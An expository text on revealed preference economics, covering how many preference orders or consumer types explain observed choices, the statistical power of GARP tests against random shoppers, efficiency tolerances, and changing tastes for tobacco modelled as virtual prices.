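With three options, there are three menus of two and one menu of three, which makes 2³ × 3 = 24 choice functions. A single order is enough to explain 6 of them, one for each way of ranking the three options. Two orders are enough to explain any of the 24, by the N − 1 result. So if someone has made one choice from every menu that can be formed from three drinks, the claim that they have two preference orders is compatible with any choices they made.

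With four options, there are 2⁶ × 3⁴ × 4 = 20,736 choice functions. One order explains 24 of them, about 0.1 percent. Two orders explain 17,664, or 85 percent, and the other 3,072 need three. Here is one that needs three:

| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| tea, coffee, juice, water | tea |
| tea, coffee, juice | coffee |
| tea, juice, water | juice |
| tea, coffee, water | water |

Only an order with tea at the top explains the first choice, and no such order explains the other three, because tea was available each time but not chosen. A single second order would have to put coffee above juice, juice above water and water above coffee, which is a cycle. So with four options, the claim that someone has two preference orders excludes only 15 percent of what they might do.

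### Second best and median

Some simple habits can take many preference orders to explain. Suppose someone always chooses the second-best option on the menu, like Sen's polite guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake. Kalai and colleagues show that the smallest number of orders that can explain these choices is log₂ N, rounded up, where N is the total number of options. Explaining choices from 1,024 slices therefore takes 10 orders.

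To see why, split the options into a better half and a worse half. If a menu has at least two options from the better half, its second best is in that half. If it has none, its second best is in the worse half. The same orders can handle both cases if they rank the better half above the worse half. If a menu has exactly one option from the better half, its second best is the best option it has from the worse half, and one additional order explains this choice by putting the worse half on top. Doubling the number of options therefore adds only one order. No shorter list of orders works, but the proof of that is longer.

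For four slices, numbered from the largest down, the construction gives

2 ≻ 1 ≻ 4 ≻ 3 and 3 ≻ 4 ≻ 1 ≻ 2.

These two orders explain every choice the guest makes, but neither involves greed. A single ranking of slices, together with a wish not to take the biggest, would explain the choices better.

Choosing the median takes more orders. Suppose a voter ranks N candidates from left to right and always picks the middle one from menus with an odd number of candidates. Explaining these choices takes more than N − 6√N orders and at most N − √N + 1. With 10,000 candidates, that is between 9,400 and 9,901 orders. Kalai and colleagues suggest that two opposed orders may explain this voter better, if the voter balances them against each other in every choice. Their method can't represent this balancing because it applies a single order to each menu.

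They "fully acknowledge the crudeness of this approach". The two orders explain the diner well partly because it is easy to say when each applies. And an observer who knows that a guest is worried about looking greedy would add greed to the description of the options, even if a short list of orders also fitted the choices. They recommend counting mainly when nothing is known beyond the choices.

### Finding the smallest number is hard

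A single order is easy to find when one exists and the record covers every menu. The option chosen from the full menu goes first, the option chosen from what remains goes second, and so on. Apesteguia and Ballester (2007), in *On the Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior*, prove that finding the shortest list of orders is much harder when the record covers an arbitrary collection of menus. Deciding whether K orders are enough is NP-complete. A proposed list of K orders is quick to check, but a method that always found one quickly would also quickly solve a large class of other problems that computer scientists regard as intractable.

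The proof starts from the NP-complete problem of deciding, given who knows whom, whether a list of people can be divided into at most K groups in which everybody knows everybody else. It treats each person as an option and gives each one a menu containing that person, everyone the person doesn't know, and a dummy item found on no other menu. The chooser always picks the person for whom the menu was written. If Ann and Bob are strangers, each is on the other's menu, so one choice puts Ann above Bob, the other puts Bob above Ann, and no single order can explain both. If a group of people all know each other, an order that puts the whole group at the top explains all their menus. The smallest number of orders needed to explain the choices therefore equals the smallest number of groups.

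Apesteguia and Ballester show that if the record covers every menu, the time required grows more slowly, though still faster than any fixed power of the record's length. But a complete record for 20 options has more than a million menus.

### How many types of milk buyer are there?

Crawford and Pendakur (2013), in *How many types are there?*, apply the same idea to shopping. They divide purchases into as few groups as possible while keeping each group consistent with a single utility function. The groups, which they call preference types, contain different households rather than different menus. According to Liang, the data cover 500 Danish households' purchases of six kinds of milk, with one month's quantities and prices for each household. Crawford and Pendakur find that four or five types explain all 500 observations, which they consider remarkably few for a sample of that size.

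Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they calculate lower and upper bounds. Kopylov (2019), in *Minimal Rationalizations*, explains that they do this by repeatedly putting the observations in random order. Cosaert (2019), in *What Types are There?*, describes a simpler version of the problem that considers only direct conflicts between two people's choices. If each person is a point and a line joins every conflicting pair, the number of types is the fewest colors needed to give joined points different colors. Cosaert applies this to Dutch data on labor supply and uses cluster analysis to decide who belongs to which type.

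The types in the milk data differ greatly in how many purchases they explain. These approximate figures follow from the ones Liang reports:

| Types allowed | Purchases still unexplained | Purchases explained by the last type added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 179 | 321 |
| 2 | 79 | 100 |
| 3 | 26 | 53 |
| 4 | 8 | 18 |
| 5 | 0 | 8 |

The fifth type explains only eight purchases, and Liang argues that these may simply be mistakes. If someone has one preference but occasionally makes mistakes, explaining every choice can take many orders, so the smallest set of orders that explains everything tends to count errors as preferences. Liang instead minimizes k + λεₖ, where k is the number of orders, εₖ is the number of choices that k orders leave unexplained, and λ is the weight on each unexplained choice. An order is then worth adding only if it explains at least 1/λ more choices. Liang recommends setting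 1/λ slightly above the expected number of errors in the data. With enough observations, this method almost certainly finds the true number of preferences, as long as errors are rare and the preferences often lead to conflicting choices.

But the number of types then depends on an error rate that the analyst has to get from somewhere else. For the milk data, a rate of 1 percent gives five types, 5 percent gives three, 15 percent gives two, and anything above 20 percent gives one.

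Even without errors, five types would be impressive only if random purchases at the same prices needed many more, which depends on the test's power. Each household appears only once, so the data can't show whether it stays in its type. Testing that would require a second month of purchases at different prices. If the types are real, each household's new purchase should be consistent with the old purchases of its own type, not just with those of any one of the types.

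### Adding a rule for when each order applies

A short list of preference orders is weak evidence of real contexts, even when it fits every choice. Suppose the diner also picks steak over frog's legs and chicken over frog's legs when those are the only two dishes. His four choices fit the explanation that frog's legs make him switch from chicken to steak. They fit equally well if he ranks chicken first on two-dish menus and steak first on three-dish menus, regardless of whether frog's legs are on them. To test which explanation is right, the restaurant could offer steak, chicken and a dish he likes less than either, such as liver. He should order chicken if frog's legs cause the switch, and steak if the number of dishes does.

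The orders themselves are also uncertain. Liang proves that choices can never show that a list of three or more orders is the only list of that length that fits them. They can show this for a list of two orders only if the best option in each order is the worst in the other. Kopylov objects to the original method for this reason, and also because its orders are hard to compute and it has no rule for when each one applies.

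The theory excludes many more choice functions if a rule determines which order the diner uses. Suppose the diner has up to two orders and must use one whenever a special dish is on the menu and the other whenever it isn't. With three dishes, this explains 18 of the 24 choice functions. It excludes the six in which someone picks a dish from the full menu but rejects it on both of the two-dish menus that include it, because no single missing dish could account for both changes. With four dishes, the choices from menus with the special dish can follow 16 patterns and the choices from the other menus can follow 6, which makes 96 combinations. Of these, 24 need only one order and are the same whichever dish is special. The other 72 differ depending on which dish is special, so the total is 24 + 4 × 72 = 312. That is 1.5 percent of all choice functions, compared with 85 percent for two orders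 without a rule.

Economists have since proposed many structured theories of this kind. *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* (2022) points to one in which the order a person uses depends on the most salient items on the menu. In others, the person follows the same procedure for every menu. In Manzini and Mariotti's 2007 theory of shortlists, a person eliminates some options by one criterion and then chooses among the rest by another. In the 2012 theory of limited attention by Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, a person has one order but may overlook some options, and removing an overlooked option doesn't change which others the person notices.

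In *Bounded rationality is rare*, Giarlotta, Petralia and Watson (2022) compare such theories by the share of choice functions they explain. Their *On the number of non-isomorphic choices on four elements* (2022) gives the counts for four options, treating functions that differ only in the names of the options as one. Multiplying these counts by 24, the number of ways to name four options, gives the figures for shortlists and limited attention below.

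| Theory | Choice functions explained, of 20,736 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One order | 24 | 0.1% |
| Shortlist with two criteria | 264 | 1.3% |
| Two orders, switched by one dish | 312 | 1.5% |
| One order with limited attention | 7,776 | 37.5% |
| Any two orders | 17,664 | 85.2% |
| Any three orders | 20,736 | 100% |

The number of orders a theory uses is a poor guide to how much it excludes. Limited attention uses only one order, but explains about 25 times as many choice functions as two orders switched by a dish. It also explains the diner, who may always prefer steak but overlook it when the only other dish is chicken. If so, he would be better off if somebody pointed out the steak, whereas the two-order theory implies that he already gets what he wants. The shortlist theory can't explain his choices, because someone who picks chicken over steak and chicken over frog's legs by shortlisting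 must also pick chicken from all three.

Kopylov adds structure differently, by requiring every order to apply to every menu. The data list all the options that a person or a population sometimes picks from each menu, and each order's best option on a menu must be among those picked from it. The diner's choices don't fit this requirement if he never orders steak when the menu has only steak and chicken. But if the analyst sets a maximum number of orders, Kopylov's method finds the shortest list of orders in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of options. If two orders are enough, they are unique in at least 95 percent of cases.

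Giarlotta and colleagues prove that as the number of options grows, the share of choice functions explained by each of the 13 structured theories they consider, including shortlists and limited attention, approaches zero. With 16 options, limited attention explains at most about one in a hundred million choice functions, while 15 preference orders without a rule still explain all of them. These shares assume that the observer sees a choice from every menu, which they acknowledge hardly ever happens. When the observer sees fewer menus, there are fewer choices that could contradict even a structured theory.

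## Shopping budgets: could random choice have passed the same test?

The share of choice functions that a theory explains is also the probability that it explains random choices. Someone who picks at random from every menu is equally likely to produce any choice function, so with four options there is an 85 percent chance that two preference orders will fit the result. A budget line contains infinitely many bundles, so nobody can count the possible shopping records, but a computer can still estimate the probability. Stephen Bronars proposed this in 1987 to measure the power of a GARP test, which is the probability that a shopper who buys at random will fail it.

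### Becker's shoppers and Bronars's test

Bronars took his random shoppers from Gary Becker's 1962 model, in which consumers spend their whole budget but are equally likely to choose any point on the budget line. Becker wanted to show that demand could respond to prices even if nobody was rational. In the soup-and-salad example, such shoppers would buy an average of 2.25 soups and 4.5 salads at Monday's prices, and 4.5 soups and 2.25 salads at Tuesday's. They buy more of the cheaper good because the budget line extends further along that good's axis. These averages satisfy GARP, so a test must use individual shoppers' records to detect random choice.

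Bronars's method keeps the prices and the amount spent on each occasion, but replaces every purchase with a random point on the same budget line. The analyst checks whether the record violates GARP, then repeats the process with new random purchases. The fraction of these random records that violate GARP estimates the test's power. Bronars ran 200 simulations. Simulation is necessary because no simple formula gives the power of these tests in general, as Sippel (1996) explains in *A Note on the Power of Revealed Preference Tests with Afriat Inefficiency*.

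For two goods and two budgets, the calculation is short. A Monday purchase of s soups comes with 9 − 2s salads, and at Tuesday's prices it would cost

s + 2(9 − 2s) = 18 − 3s.

This is 9 or less if s is at least 3. The shopper can buy at most 4.5 soups with 9 on Monday, so one third of Monday's line was also affordable on Tuesday. By symmetry, one third of Tuesday's line was affordable on Monday. The two purchases violate GARP only if both fall in these thirds, so the power is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and eight out of nine random shoppers would pass.

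The same number follows from what the theory predicts. Crawford and De Rock show how past purchases limit which points on a new budget line a consumer can choose without violating GARP. If the shopper buys 4 soups and 1 salad on Monday, GARP rules out a third of Tuesday's line. If the shopper buys 2 soups and 5 salads instead, GARP rules out nothing. A random Monday purchase restricts Tuesday's line in this way a third of the time, so on average GARP rules out one ninth of the line.

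Some budgets give the test no power. If the shopper had 20 to spend on Tuesday, every bundle on Monday's line would be affordable on Tuesday, but no bundle on Tuesday's line would be affordable on Monday. The two lines would never cross, so no pair of purchases could violate GARP. This happens often in national statistics because incomes grow from year to year while relative prices change slowly. Sippel found only one crossing, between 1948 and 1949, in a series of American consumption data from 1947 to 1987. Bronars got much higher power from American data by using consumption per person, which grows more slowly and gives more crossings.

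### How context variables reduce power

Suppose the shopper makes four purchases, two at Monday's prices and two at Tuesday's. Two purchases at the same prices can't conflict, because each costs exactly 9. The record violates GARP if at least one purchase at each set of prices falls in the conflicting third. For each set of prices, the probability of at least one such purchase is 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, so the power is 5/9 × 5/9 = 25/81, or 31 percent.

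A context variable with two values, rainy and dry, allows the shopper a different utility function for each. If it rained on one occasion at each set of prices and was dry on the other, each context has one pair of purchases that can conflict. A random shopper passes in a given context with probability 8/9 and in both with probability 64/81, so the test's power is 17/81. But if it rained both times soup was expensive and was dry both times salad was expensive, each context contains only one budget, so every record passes.

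Letting the analyst pick the labels after seeing the purchases weakens the test more. There are two ways to divide the four purchases into cells that each hold one purchase at each set of prices. If the analyst may use either one, the theory fails only when both divisions contain a conflict, which happens with probability 9/81. If the analyst may use any division into two cells, the theory never fails, because sorting the purchases by price always avoids a conflict.

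| Grouping of the four purchases | Power |
|---|---|
| One cell | 25/81 (31%) |
| Two cells, each with both budgets, fixed in advance | 17/81 (21%) |
| Two cells, each with both budgets, chosen afterwards | 9/81 (11%) |
| Two cells, each with only one budget | 0 |

The number of contexts matters less than how much prices vary within them. With ten purchases at each set of prices, the test has 97 percent power if all the purchases share one context. Splitting them into ten contexts, each with one purchase at each set of prices, still leaves 69 percent, but splitting them into two contexts that separate the prices leaves none. A theory that lets tastes vary with the season is therefore untestable if soup is expensive every winter and cheap every summer, even though the seasons are few and publicly known.

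The same calculation works for menus when the context variable is what a person noticed. *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention* (2022) tests such theories on experimental subjects. The loosest version of the theory fits 96 percent of simulated subjects who choose uniformly at random, and 88 percent of those who draw their choices from the ones real subjects made. No simulated subject passes once the theory requires people to consider at least six options at a time. Attention is still unobserved in that version, but the analyst can no longer explain an awkward choice by assuming that the person saw almost nothing else.

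### Subtracting the random pass rate

A high pass rate is impressive only if random shoppers would have done worse. The economist Reinhard Selten turned this into an index of predictive success, which he first used with Wilhelm Krischker in 1983 to compare theories of bargaining among groups. As Selten defines it in *Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success*,

m = r − a,

where r is the share of observations that fit the theory and a is the share of all possible outcomes that would fit it. For a GARP test, a is usually one minus Bronars's power. The index is 1 if everybody passes a test that random choice never passes, and −1 in the opposite case. It is 0 if real people pass exactly as often as random ones.

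In the soup-and-salad example with two purchases, a is 8/9, so the index can't exceed 1/9 even if every real shopper passes. With four purchases, the highest possible value is 25/81 if they are all in one cell, and 17/81 if they are split into a rain cell and a dry cell that each contain both budgets. If each budget has its own cell, all real and random shoppers pass and the index is 0. Adding a context variable raises the index only if it raises the pass rate of real shoppers more than that of random ones.

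Beatty and Crawford brought the index into revealed preference testing in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand* (2010; journal version 2011). They built on the axioms Selten gave for the index in 1991 and applied it to a large panel of Spanish consumers. They asked whether passing a test is a success for economic theory or a sign that almost any behavior would have passed. They concluded that correcting for how easy the test is to pass can radically change how successful the theory looks.

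Demuynck (2015) shows the size of the correction in *Statistical inference for measures of predictive success*, using 671 households from a Spanish expenditure survey. Each household reported eight consecutive quarters of spending on 14 categories of goods, and every household in the sample bought tobacco in every quarter. Demuynck compared four theories:

- The basic theory is GARP, which requires one utility function for the household but lets total spending vary freely.
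- The life-cycle theory also requires the household to plan its spending over time, with a constant discount rate.
- The habit theory is the life-cycle theory with one context variable, the amount of tobacco bought in the previous quarter.
- The addiction-stock theory replaces that variable with a stock of past smoking, which grows with each purchase and wears off over time.

The pass rates here follow from the differences and ratios that Demuynck reports.

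| Theory | Households that pass | Random shoppers that pass | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARP | 92% | 91% | 0.012 | 1.01 |
| Life cycle | 0.15% | 0.02% | 0.001 | 6.67 |
| Life cycle with habit | 26% | 23% | 0.033 | 1.15 |
| Life cycle with addiction stock | 53% | 38% | 0.151 | 1.40 |

The households' GARP pass rate is 92 percent, but random shoppers with the same budgets pass 91 percent of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.008 to 0.033, so the households may be no more consistent than chance. They may still be maximizing utility, but we can't tell from eight quarters of their spending.

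The habit variable raises the pass rate of the life-cycle theory from one household to about a quarter of them. The pass rate for random shoppers rises by nearly as much, and Demuynck can't reject the hypothesis that the two life-cycle theories predict equally well. The addiction stock also lets past smoking change present tastes, but with it the households' pass rate is 15 percentage points above that of random shoppers, compared with 3 points for the habit variable. The 15-point difference has a confidence interval from 11 to 19 points and is the only one of the four differences that is clearly above zero.

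The ratio r/a instead ranks the life-cycle theory first, even though only one household passes its test, because random shoppers almost never do. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) points out that a ratio can favor a theory that explains hardly anyone, as long as it explains even fewer random choosers. Studies therefore use the difference more often.

*When Does Static Willingness to Pay Mislead?* (2026) also allows for habits, in a test of whether 2,282 households choose food for characteristics such as sugar and sodium. Without habits, 52.4 percent of the households pass, and with them 54.7 percent do. Allowing all 23 characteristics to be habit-forming, instead of sugar alone, changes the result for no more than two households, so a long list of context variables doesn't always make a test easier to pass. The paper also notes that adding hidden product attributes would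 raise the pass rate mechanically. As in the Spanish data, whether the 2.3-point gain from habits counts as success depends on how many random shoppers would pass with habits allowed.

### Allowing people to waste 5 percent

Real shoppers often violate GARP by small amounts. In an experiment Sippel published in 1997, subjects chose from ten budgets covering eight goods, and 57 percent of the subjects violated GARP. Few of the violations were severe by Afriat's efficiency index, so many economists would count most of these subjects as nearly rational. Economists commonly pass anyone whose index is at least 0.95, a tolerance of 5 percent.

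Sippel's 1996 note showed how much power this gives up. He took prices and spending from three sources: his own experiment, a study of a token economy, and American national statistics. For each, he simulated 1,000 random records and tested them at 11 levels of efficiency, from 1 down to 0.9. Almost 90 percent of the random records passed at 0.95, and more than 97 percent passed at 0.9. Pass rates were this high even for the experiments, where prices varied considerably and many budgets crossed.

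Other researchers had drawn strong conclusions from tests at these levels. In one Swiss study, only 5.9 percent of the households remained inconsistent at 0.95. In the token-economy data, 37 of 38 people passed with a tolerance of 10 percent, and James Cox had called their choices highly consistent with utility theory. Sippel replied that at 90 percent efficiency the theory no longer had any implications to distinguish it from random behavior, though he didn't conclude that people are as irrational as a random number generator. He recommended replacing the tolerance with statistical tests that model errors in the data.

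A small tolerance matters so much because random choices can violate GARP often while wasting little money. In the soup-and-salad example, one price is always double the other, and a 5 percent tolerance lowers the power only from 11 to 9 percent. Suppose instead that the prices are 1.1 and 1 on Monday and the reverse on Tuesday. The budget lines then cross near the middle, and the conflicting part of each line grows from a third to almost half. The power is 23 percent if the test allows no waste, but most of the violations are tiny. The power falls below 5 percent with a 5 percent tolerance and to zero with a 10 percent tolerance, because no choices from such similar budgets can waste 10 percent.

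A test that makes many demands at once can allow for a few mistakes and still be hard to pass by choosing at random. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) tests whether experimental subjects make each of several decisions in isolation, and allows for mistakes by ignoring a fixed number of choices. On one test that compares two decisions, random subjects pass 9 percent of the time with no mistakes allowed, 26 percent with one and 41 percent with two. On the full test for the same behavior, they pass about once in ten million tries with no mistakes allowed and 80 times in ten million with two.

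### Are random shoppers too easy to beat?

Many economists consider uniform random choice too naive a benchmark, because nobody shops that way. A test might catch Becker's random shoppers every time and still miss the mistakes that people actually make. Bronars called random behavior a "rather naive alternative", but used that as a reason to distrust any test with little power against it. Low power against random shoppers therefore counts against a test much more than high power counts in its favor. Hal Varian gave critics the practical reply that few other models of irrational behavior can be simulated from prices and purchases alone.

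In *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013) looked for a better benchmark than Bronars's random shoppers. They observe that power depends on where people choose as well as on where the budgets cross. Suppose that all shoppers spend between one third and two thirds of their money on soup, and choose at random within this range. Their purchases never fall in a conflicting third, so they all pass. Bronars's method would still report a power of 1/9, because its simulated shoppers also buy extreme bundles that these shoppers never buy.

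One remedy is the bootstrap, which replaces each purchase with one drawn from the choices that people in the study actually made. For the shoppers just described, it would correctly report a power of zero. Andreoni and colleagues also propose three indices that measure how close a record that passes came to failing:

- The Afriat power index measures how far budgets would have to expand before the record violated GARP.
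- The jittering index measures how much random noise the analyst would have to add to the choices to give the test power.
- The optimal placement index compares the budgets in the experiment with the best ones the experimenter could have offered, given how people chose.

The Afriat power index is the efficiency index in reverse. It measures how much budgets would have to grow before a passing record failed. Suppose the shopper had bought 2 soups and 5 salads on Monday, and 5 soups and 2 salads on Tuesday. Each purchase cost 9, and the other day's bundle would have cost 12, so the record passes and would keep passing until the budgets were a third larger. If a 1 percent increase would make a record fail, the test was much more sensitive.

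Hjertstrand (2019) keeps the random shopper but makes only part of the spending random. In *Power Against Random Expenditure Allocation for Revealed Preference Tests*, the share of the budget that a simulated shopper spends on good k is

(1 − λ)wₖ + λuₖ,

where wₖ is the share the real shopper spent, uₖ is a uniformly random share, and λ is the fraction of spending left to chance. At λ = 1 this is Bronars's method. Raising λ from 0 to 1 traces out a curve that shows how random a shopper must be before the test notices.

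The curve can stay flat over a wide range of λ. For example, suppose a soup-and-salad shopper spends half the money on each good every day. To reach a conflicting third, the simulated shopper must spend at least two thirds on the more expensive good, which is impossible unless λ is greater than 1/3. At λ = 1/2, when half the budget is left to chance, one purchase in six falls in a conflicting third and the test's power is only 1/36.

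Hjertstrand found similar curves in an experiment on generosity by James Andreoni and John Miller. Subjects divided tokens between themselves and a stranger at various exchange rates, which act as the prices of the two people's payoffs. Of the 142 subjects who made eight decisions each, 91 percent satisfied GARP, and Andreoni and Miller reported a power of 78 percent using Bronars's method. For most of the subjects who passed, power was essentially zero when 20 percent or less of spending was random. On average, it reached 50 percent only when about 72 percent of spending was random.

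A second version of the method centers the random shares on the shares each person chose, and its average power for the same subjects is only 37 percent even when all the spending is left to chance. Someone who keeps every token has a share of zero for the stranger, and random variation centered on zero leaves it there. That person's choices therefore can't contradict each other, although they are sensible for someone selfish.

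The test has much more power when subjects make more decisions. Raymond Fisman, Shachar Kariv and Daniel Markovits ran a similar experiment in which 76 subjects made 50 decisions each. Most subjects violated GARP to some degree, so Hjertstrand gave each simulated shopper the same tolerance that the real subject needed to pass. Even so, the average power was 80 percent when half of spending was random, compared with 28 percent for the subjects who made eight decisions.

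### Treating randomness as the null hypothesis

Selten's index and Bronars's power describe a whole test or a whole group of people, so neither can be used to judge whether one shopper with an efficiency index of 0.93 is rational enough. Economists usually apply a fixed cutoff, but Varian admitted that he chose 0.95 mainly for sentimental reasons. In *Are consumers rational?*, Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021) derive a separate cutoff for each person. They reverse the usual burden of proof by presuming that a consumer chooses at random until the data show otherwise.

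Their test starts from the proportions in which the consumer bought the goods on each occasion. They define a random consumer as one who draws these proportions from a distribution that doesn't depend on prices or income. The distribution can have any shape, so the analyst doesn't need to assume that people spread their purchases evenly along the budget line. If the consumer is random, the observed proportions were equally likely to occur in any order. The analyst therefore shuffles them among the budgets, scales each bundle to cost the amount actually spent, and calculates the efficiency index of each shuffled record. If the real record scores higher than, say, 95 percent of the shuffled ones, the analyst rejects randomness.

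The shopper bought soup and salad in a ratio of 4 to 1 on Monday and 1 to 4 on Tuesday. Swapping the ratios gives 1.5 soups and 6 salads on Monday, and 6 soups and 1.5 salads on Tuesday. The swapped choices have a perfect efficiency index of 1, while the actual choices have an index of 2/3, so the actual choices fit utility maximization less well.

Two purchases are too few to reject random choice, because the better of their two possible orders would come up half the time by chance. Three purchases have six possible orders and four have 24, so a result at the 5 percent level requires at least four purchases. Cherchye and colleagues apply the test to longer records, with 26 observations per person in a consumer panel and 50 in an experiment.

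Cherchye and colleagues say that the method can test other theories of behavior, given a suitable measure of how well each theory fits. For a theory with context labels, this could be the lowest efficiency index among the cells. If every purchase has its own label, the real record and every shuffled record score 1, so the test never rejects randomness. A context variable that fits any record would therefore gain no support from this test.

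Reversing the burden of proof also has a drawback. Someone who always buys equal numbers of soups and salads satisfies GARP perfectly, and may like to eat them together. But shuffling identical proportions changes nothing, so the test can never distinguish this person from a random shopper who happens to have only one habit.

### How many purchases are enough?

In *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026) ask how many observations it takes to detect any deviation from rationality of a given size, without assuming a particular kind of irrational shopper. They compare passing a test on ten purchases to passing a ten-question multiple-choice exam by guessing.

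Their answer assumes that demand is smooth, meaning that small changes in prices or income never cause large jumps in what a person buys. If an analyst sees enough purchases at randomly sampled prices, any smooth rule that fits them must be close to the person's real rule, even at prices the analyst never saw. So if the real rule is far from every rational one, no rational rule can fit the purchases, and the person fails the test. A rational person never fails, however many purchases the analyst collects.

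Let ε be the average distance between a person's demand and the nearest rational demand, and let δ be the acceptable risk of missing it. A sufficient number of observations is of the order of

(1/ε²) · [ln²(1/ε) · (L/ε)^(ℓ+1) + ln(1/δ)],

where ℓ is the number of goods and L limits how quickly purchases can change with prices and income. If only relative prices and income matter, the exponent falls to ℓ. Even then, with four goods, halving the deviation that one wants to detect raises this number at least 64-fold.

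The required samples were far smaller in simulations. Gauthier and colleagues began with rational shoppers who spend a fixed fraction of their budget on each of four goods, then added an irrational disturbance to their demand. They looked for the smallest sample that identified at least 90 percent of these shoppers as irrational. Halving the disturbance increased that sample by about 37 percent. Tests of more specific theories generally needed fewer observations, because each purchase has more chances to contradict such a theory. For example, the theory of homothetic preferences says that a richer person buys the same goods in the same proportions as a poorer one with the same tastes. Testing it took a small sample, whose size hardly depended on the size of the disturbance.

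The simulated prices ranged from 0.01 to 10, which is more variation than real shoppers see, so real tests would need larger samples. Gauthier and colleagues also describe their theorems as mainly showing what is possible. To use the formula, an analyst must know how smooth the person's demand is and how prices are distributed. If a theory allows a different utility function in each context, this guarantee requires enough observations in each context, because the analyst can't infer preferences in the rain from purchases in dry weather.

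### The same people in an experiment and a supermarket

Many economists treat the efficiency index as a measure of how well someone makes decisions, and some have linked it to wealth. If it measures a general ability, people who choose consistently in one setting should also do so in another. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* with customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They had two years of monthly meat and vegetable purchases for 1,055 customers, who also made 22 investment decisions in an experiment. In each decision, the participant divided 100 tokens between two accounts with different exchange rates, one of which would be randomly chosen to pay out.

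People's consistency in the supermarket was uncorrelated with their consistency in the experiment. This held for four measures of consistency, and also when Chen and colleagues accounted for differences in power. In a second experiment, 302 other customers made decisions about risk, sharing money and food, and their consistency was moderately correlated across the three tasks. Within the supermarket, correlations between types of food and between periods were generally low. The index doesn't seem to measure a single skill that people use both in the laboratory and in shops.

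Chen and colleagues found that choices in the supermarket were more random than those in the experiment. They also found that consistency in the supermarket varied with the season, the time of day, discounts and the person's shopping experience. Consistency in the experiment depended more on practice, rules of thumb and cognitive ability. Some of the apparent randomness in the supermarket may therefore be a response to circumstances the test leaves out.

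Crawford (2026) estimates from scanner data that poor decisions cost households an average of about half their day-to-day consumption budgets. How people felt about their material circumstances explained as much about the quality of their decisions as the circumstances themselves did. Stress and worry were associated with better choices, perhaps because worried people pay more attention to what they buy. An earlier scanner study by Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum also found widespread violations, but concluded that they cost shoppers little.

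Discounts can make a sensible shopper look inconsistent even when their feelings and tastes haven't changed. Chen and colleagues used shelf prices rather than what people paid after discounts. Suppose the soup-and-salad shopper's shelf price for soup was 2 on Monday, but a promotion cut it to 0.5. Monday's 4 soups and 1 salad then cost 3, while Tuesday's bundle would have cost 4.5, so Monday's purchase no longer reveals a preference over Tuesday's and the violation disappears. As with the unrecorded bread, the analyst could settle the matter with a receipt and still require one utility function for both days.

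## British tobacco purchases: explaining demand by changing tastes

Between 1980 and 2000, tobacco became much more expensive in Britain relative to other everyday goods, and people bought less of it. They also learned more about the health effects of smoking. A government that wants less smoking can raise taxes or pay for information campaigns, so it would like to know how much of the fall came from price and how much from taste. In the Institute for Fiscal Studies working paper *Prices versus preferences*, Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015) tried to separate the two, using a method that lets only the taste for tobacco change over time.

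### A price that nobody pays

In their theory, a consumer in period t chooses the affordable bundle with the highest value of

v(q) + αₜq¹,

where q is the bundle and q¹ is the amount of tobacco in it. The base utility function v is the same in every period. The number αₜ is the context variable. It raises or lowers the utility of each unit of tobacco in period t, so a negative αₜ means that the consumer likes tobacco less than v alone implies.

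This theory looks strict because no change in αₜ can alter how the consumer ranks two bundles with equal amounts of tobacco, or how much bread the consumer would give up for another pint of milk. By contrast, the labels in the soup-and-salad example allowed a completely new utility function each day.

A change in taste has the same effect on purchases as a change in price. Let λₜ be the utility of an extra unit of money, as in Afriat's inequalities. Then αₜ/λₜ is the taste change expressed in money, and

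virtual price = market price − αₜ/λₜ.

Suppose a pack of cigarettes costs 5 and a smoker's taste for cigarettes falls by an amount worth 2 per pack. The smoker now buys the same bundle of goods as someone with the old tastes who faces a price of 7 and has just enough money to buy that bundle. Adams and colleagues therefore compare a successful health campaign to a "taste tax". If tastes fall far enough, the smoker would smoke as much as before only if paid to.

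They use this equivalence in their first theorem to test the theory. A record of purchases fits the theory exactly when it satisfies GARP with some non-negative virtual prices for tobacco and market prices for all other goods.

### Why one changing taste fits any record

The second theorem is that such virtual prices always exist if the consumer buys a different amount of tobacco in every period. The theory then fits any purchases, even though only one taste can change.

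The same method works for the soup-and-salad shopper, with soup in place of tobacco. The shopper bought 4 soups and 1 salad on Monday, and 1 soup and 4 salads on Tuesday, when soup cost 1 and salad cost 2. Let π be the virtual price of soup on Tuesday. At that price, Tuesday's bundle costs π + 8 and Monday's costs 4π + 2. If π is above 2, Monday's bundle costs more, so Tuesday's purchase no longer reveals a preference over it and the conflict disappears. A drop in the shopper's taste for soup between the two days, worth more than 1 per soup, then explains the purchases.

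For any number of periods and goods, the proof likewise raises the virtual price of tobacco in each period until differences in the cost of tobacco outweigh all other differences in cost between bundles. A purchased bundle is then revealed preferred to another exactly when it contains more tobacco. The revealed preferences can't form a cycle, because they follow the amount of tobacco. The resulting base utility function ranks the observed bundles by tobacco content alone.

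The theorem requires the amounts to differ, but the difference can be tiny. If the shopper also buys 10 cigarettes on both days, any virtual price for cigarettes adds the same cost to both bundles, so a changing taste for cigarettes can't remove the conflict over soup and salad. But if the shopper buys 11 cigarettes on Tuesday instead, a virtual price above 3 on Monday makes the record consistent. At a price of 3, Monday's bundle (9 + 30) and Tuesday's (6 + 33) both cost 39. At any higher price, Tuesday's bundle costs more, so the shopper could not have afforded it on Monday.

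### A missing price does the same

The same calculation applies if cigarettes have an ordinary market price that nobody recorded. Varian (1988), in *Revealed Preference with a Subset of Goods*, proved that if one good's price is missing, GARP only has to hold among purchases that include equal amounts of that good. If the amounts all differ, any set of purchases can satisfy GARP. The proof makes spending on the unpriced good so large that it outweighs every other comparison. In the cigarette example, the shopper would have to spend more than 30 on cigarettes on a day when food cost 9.

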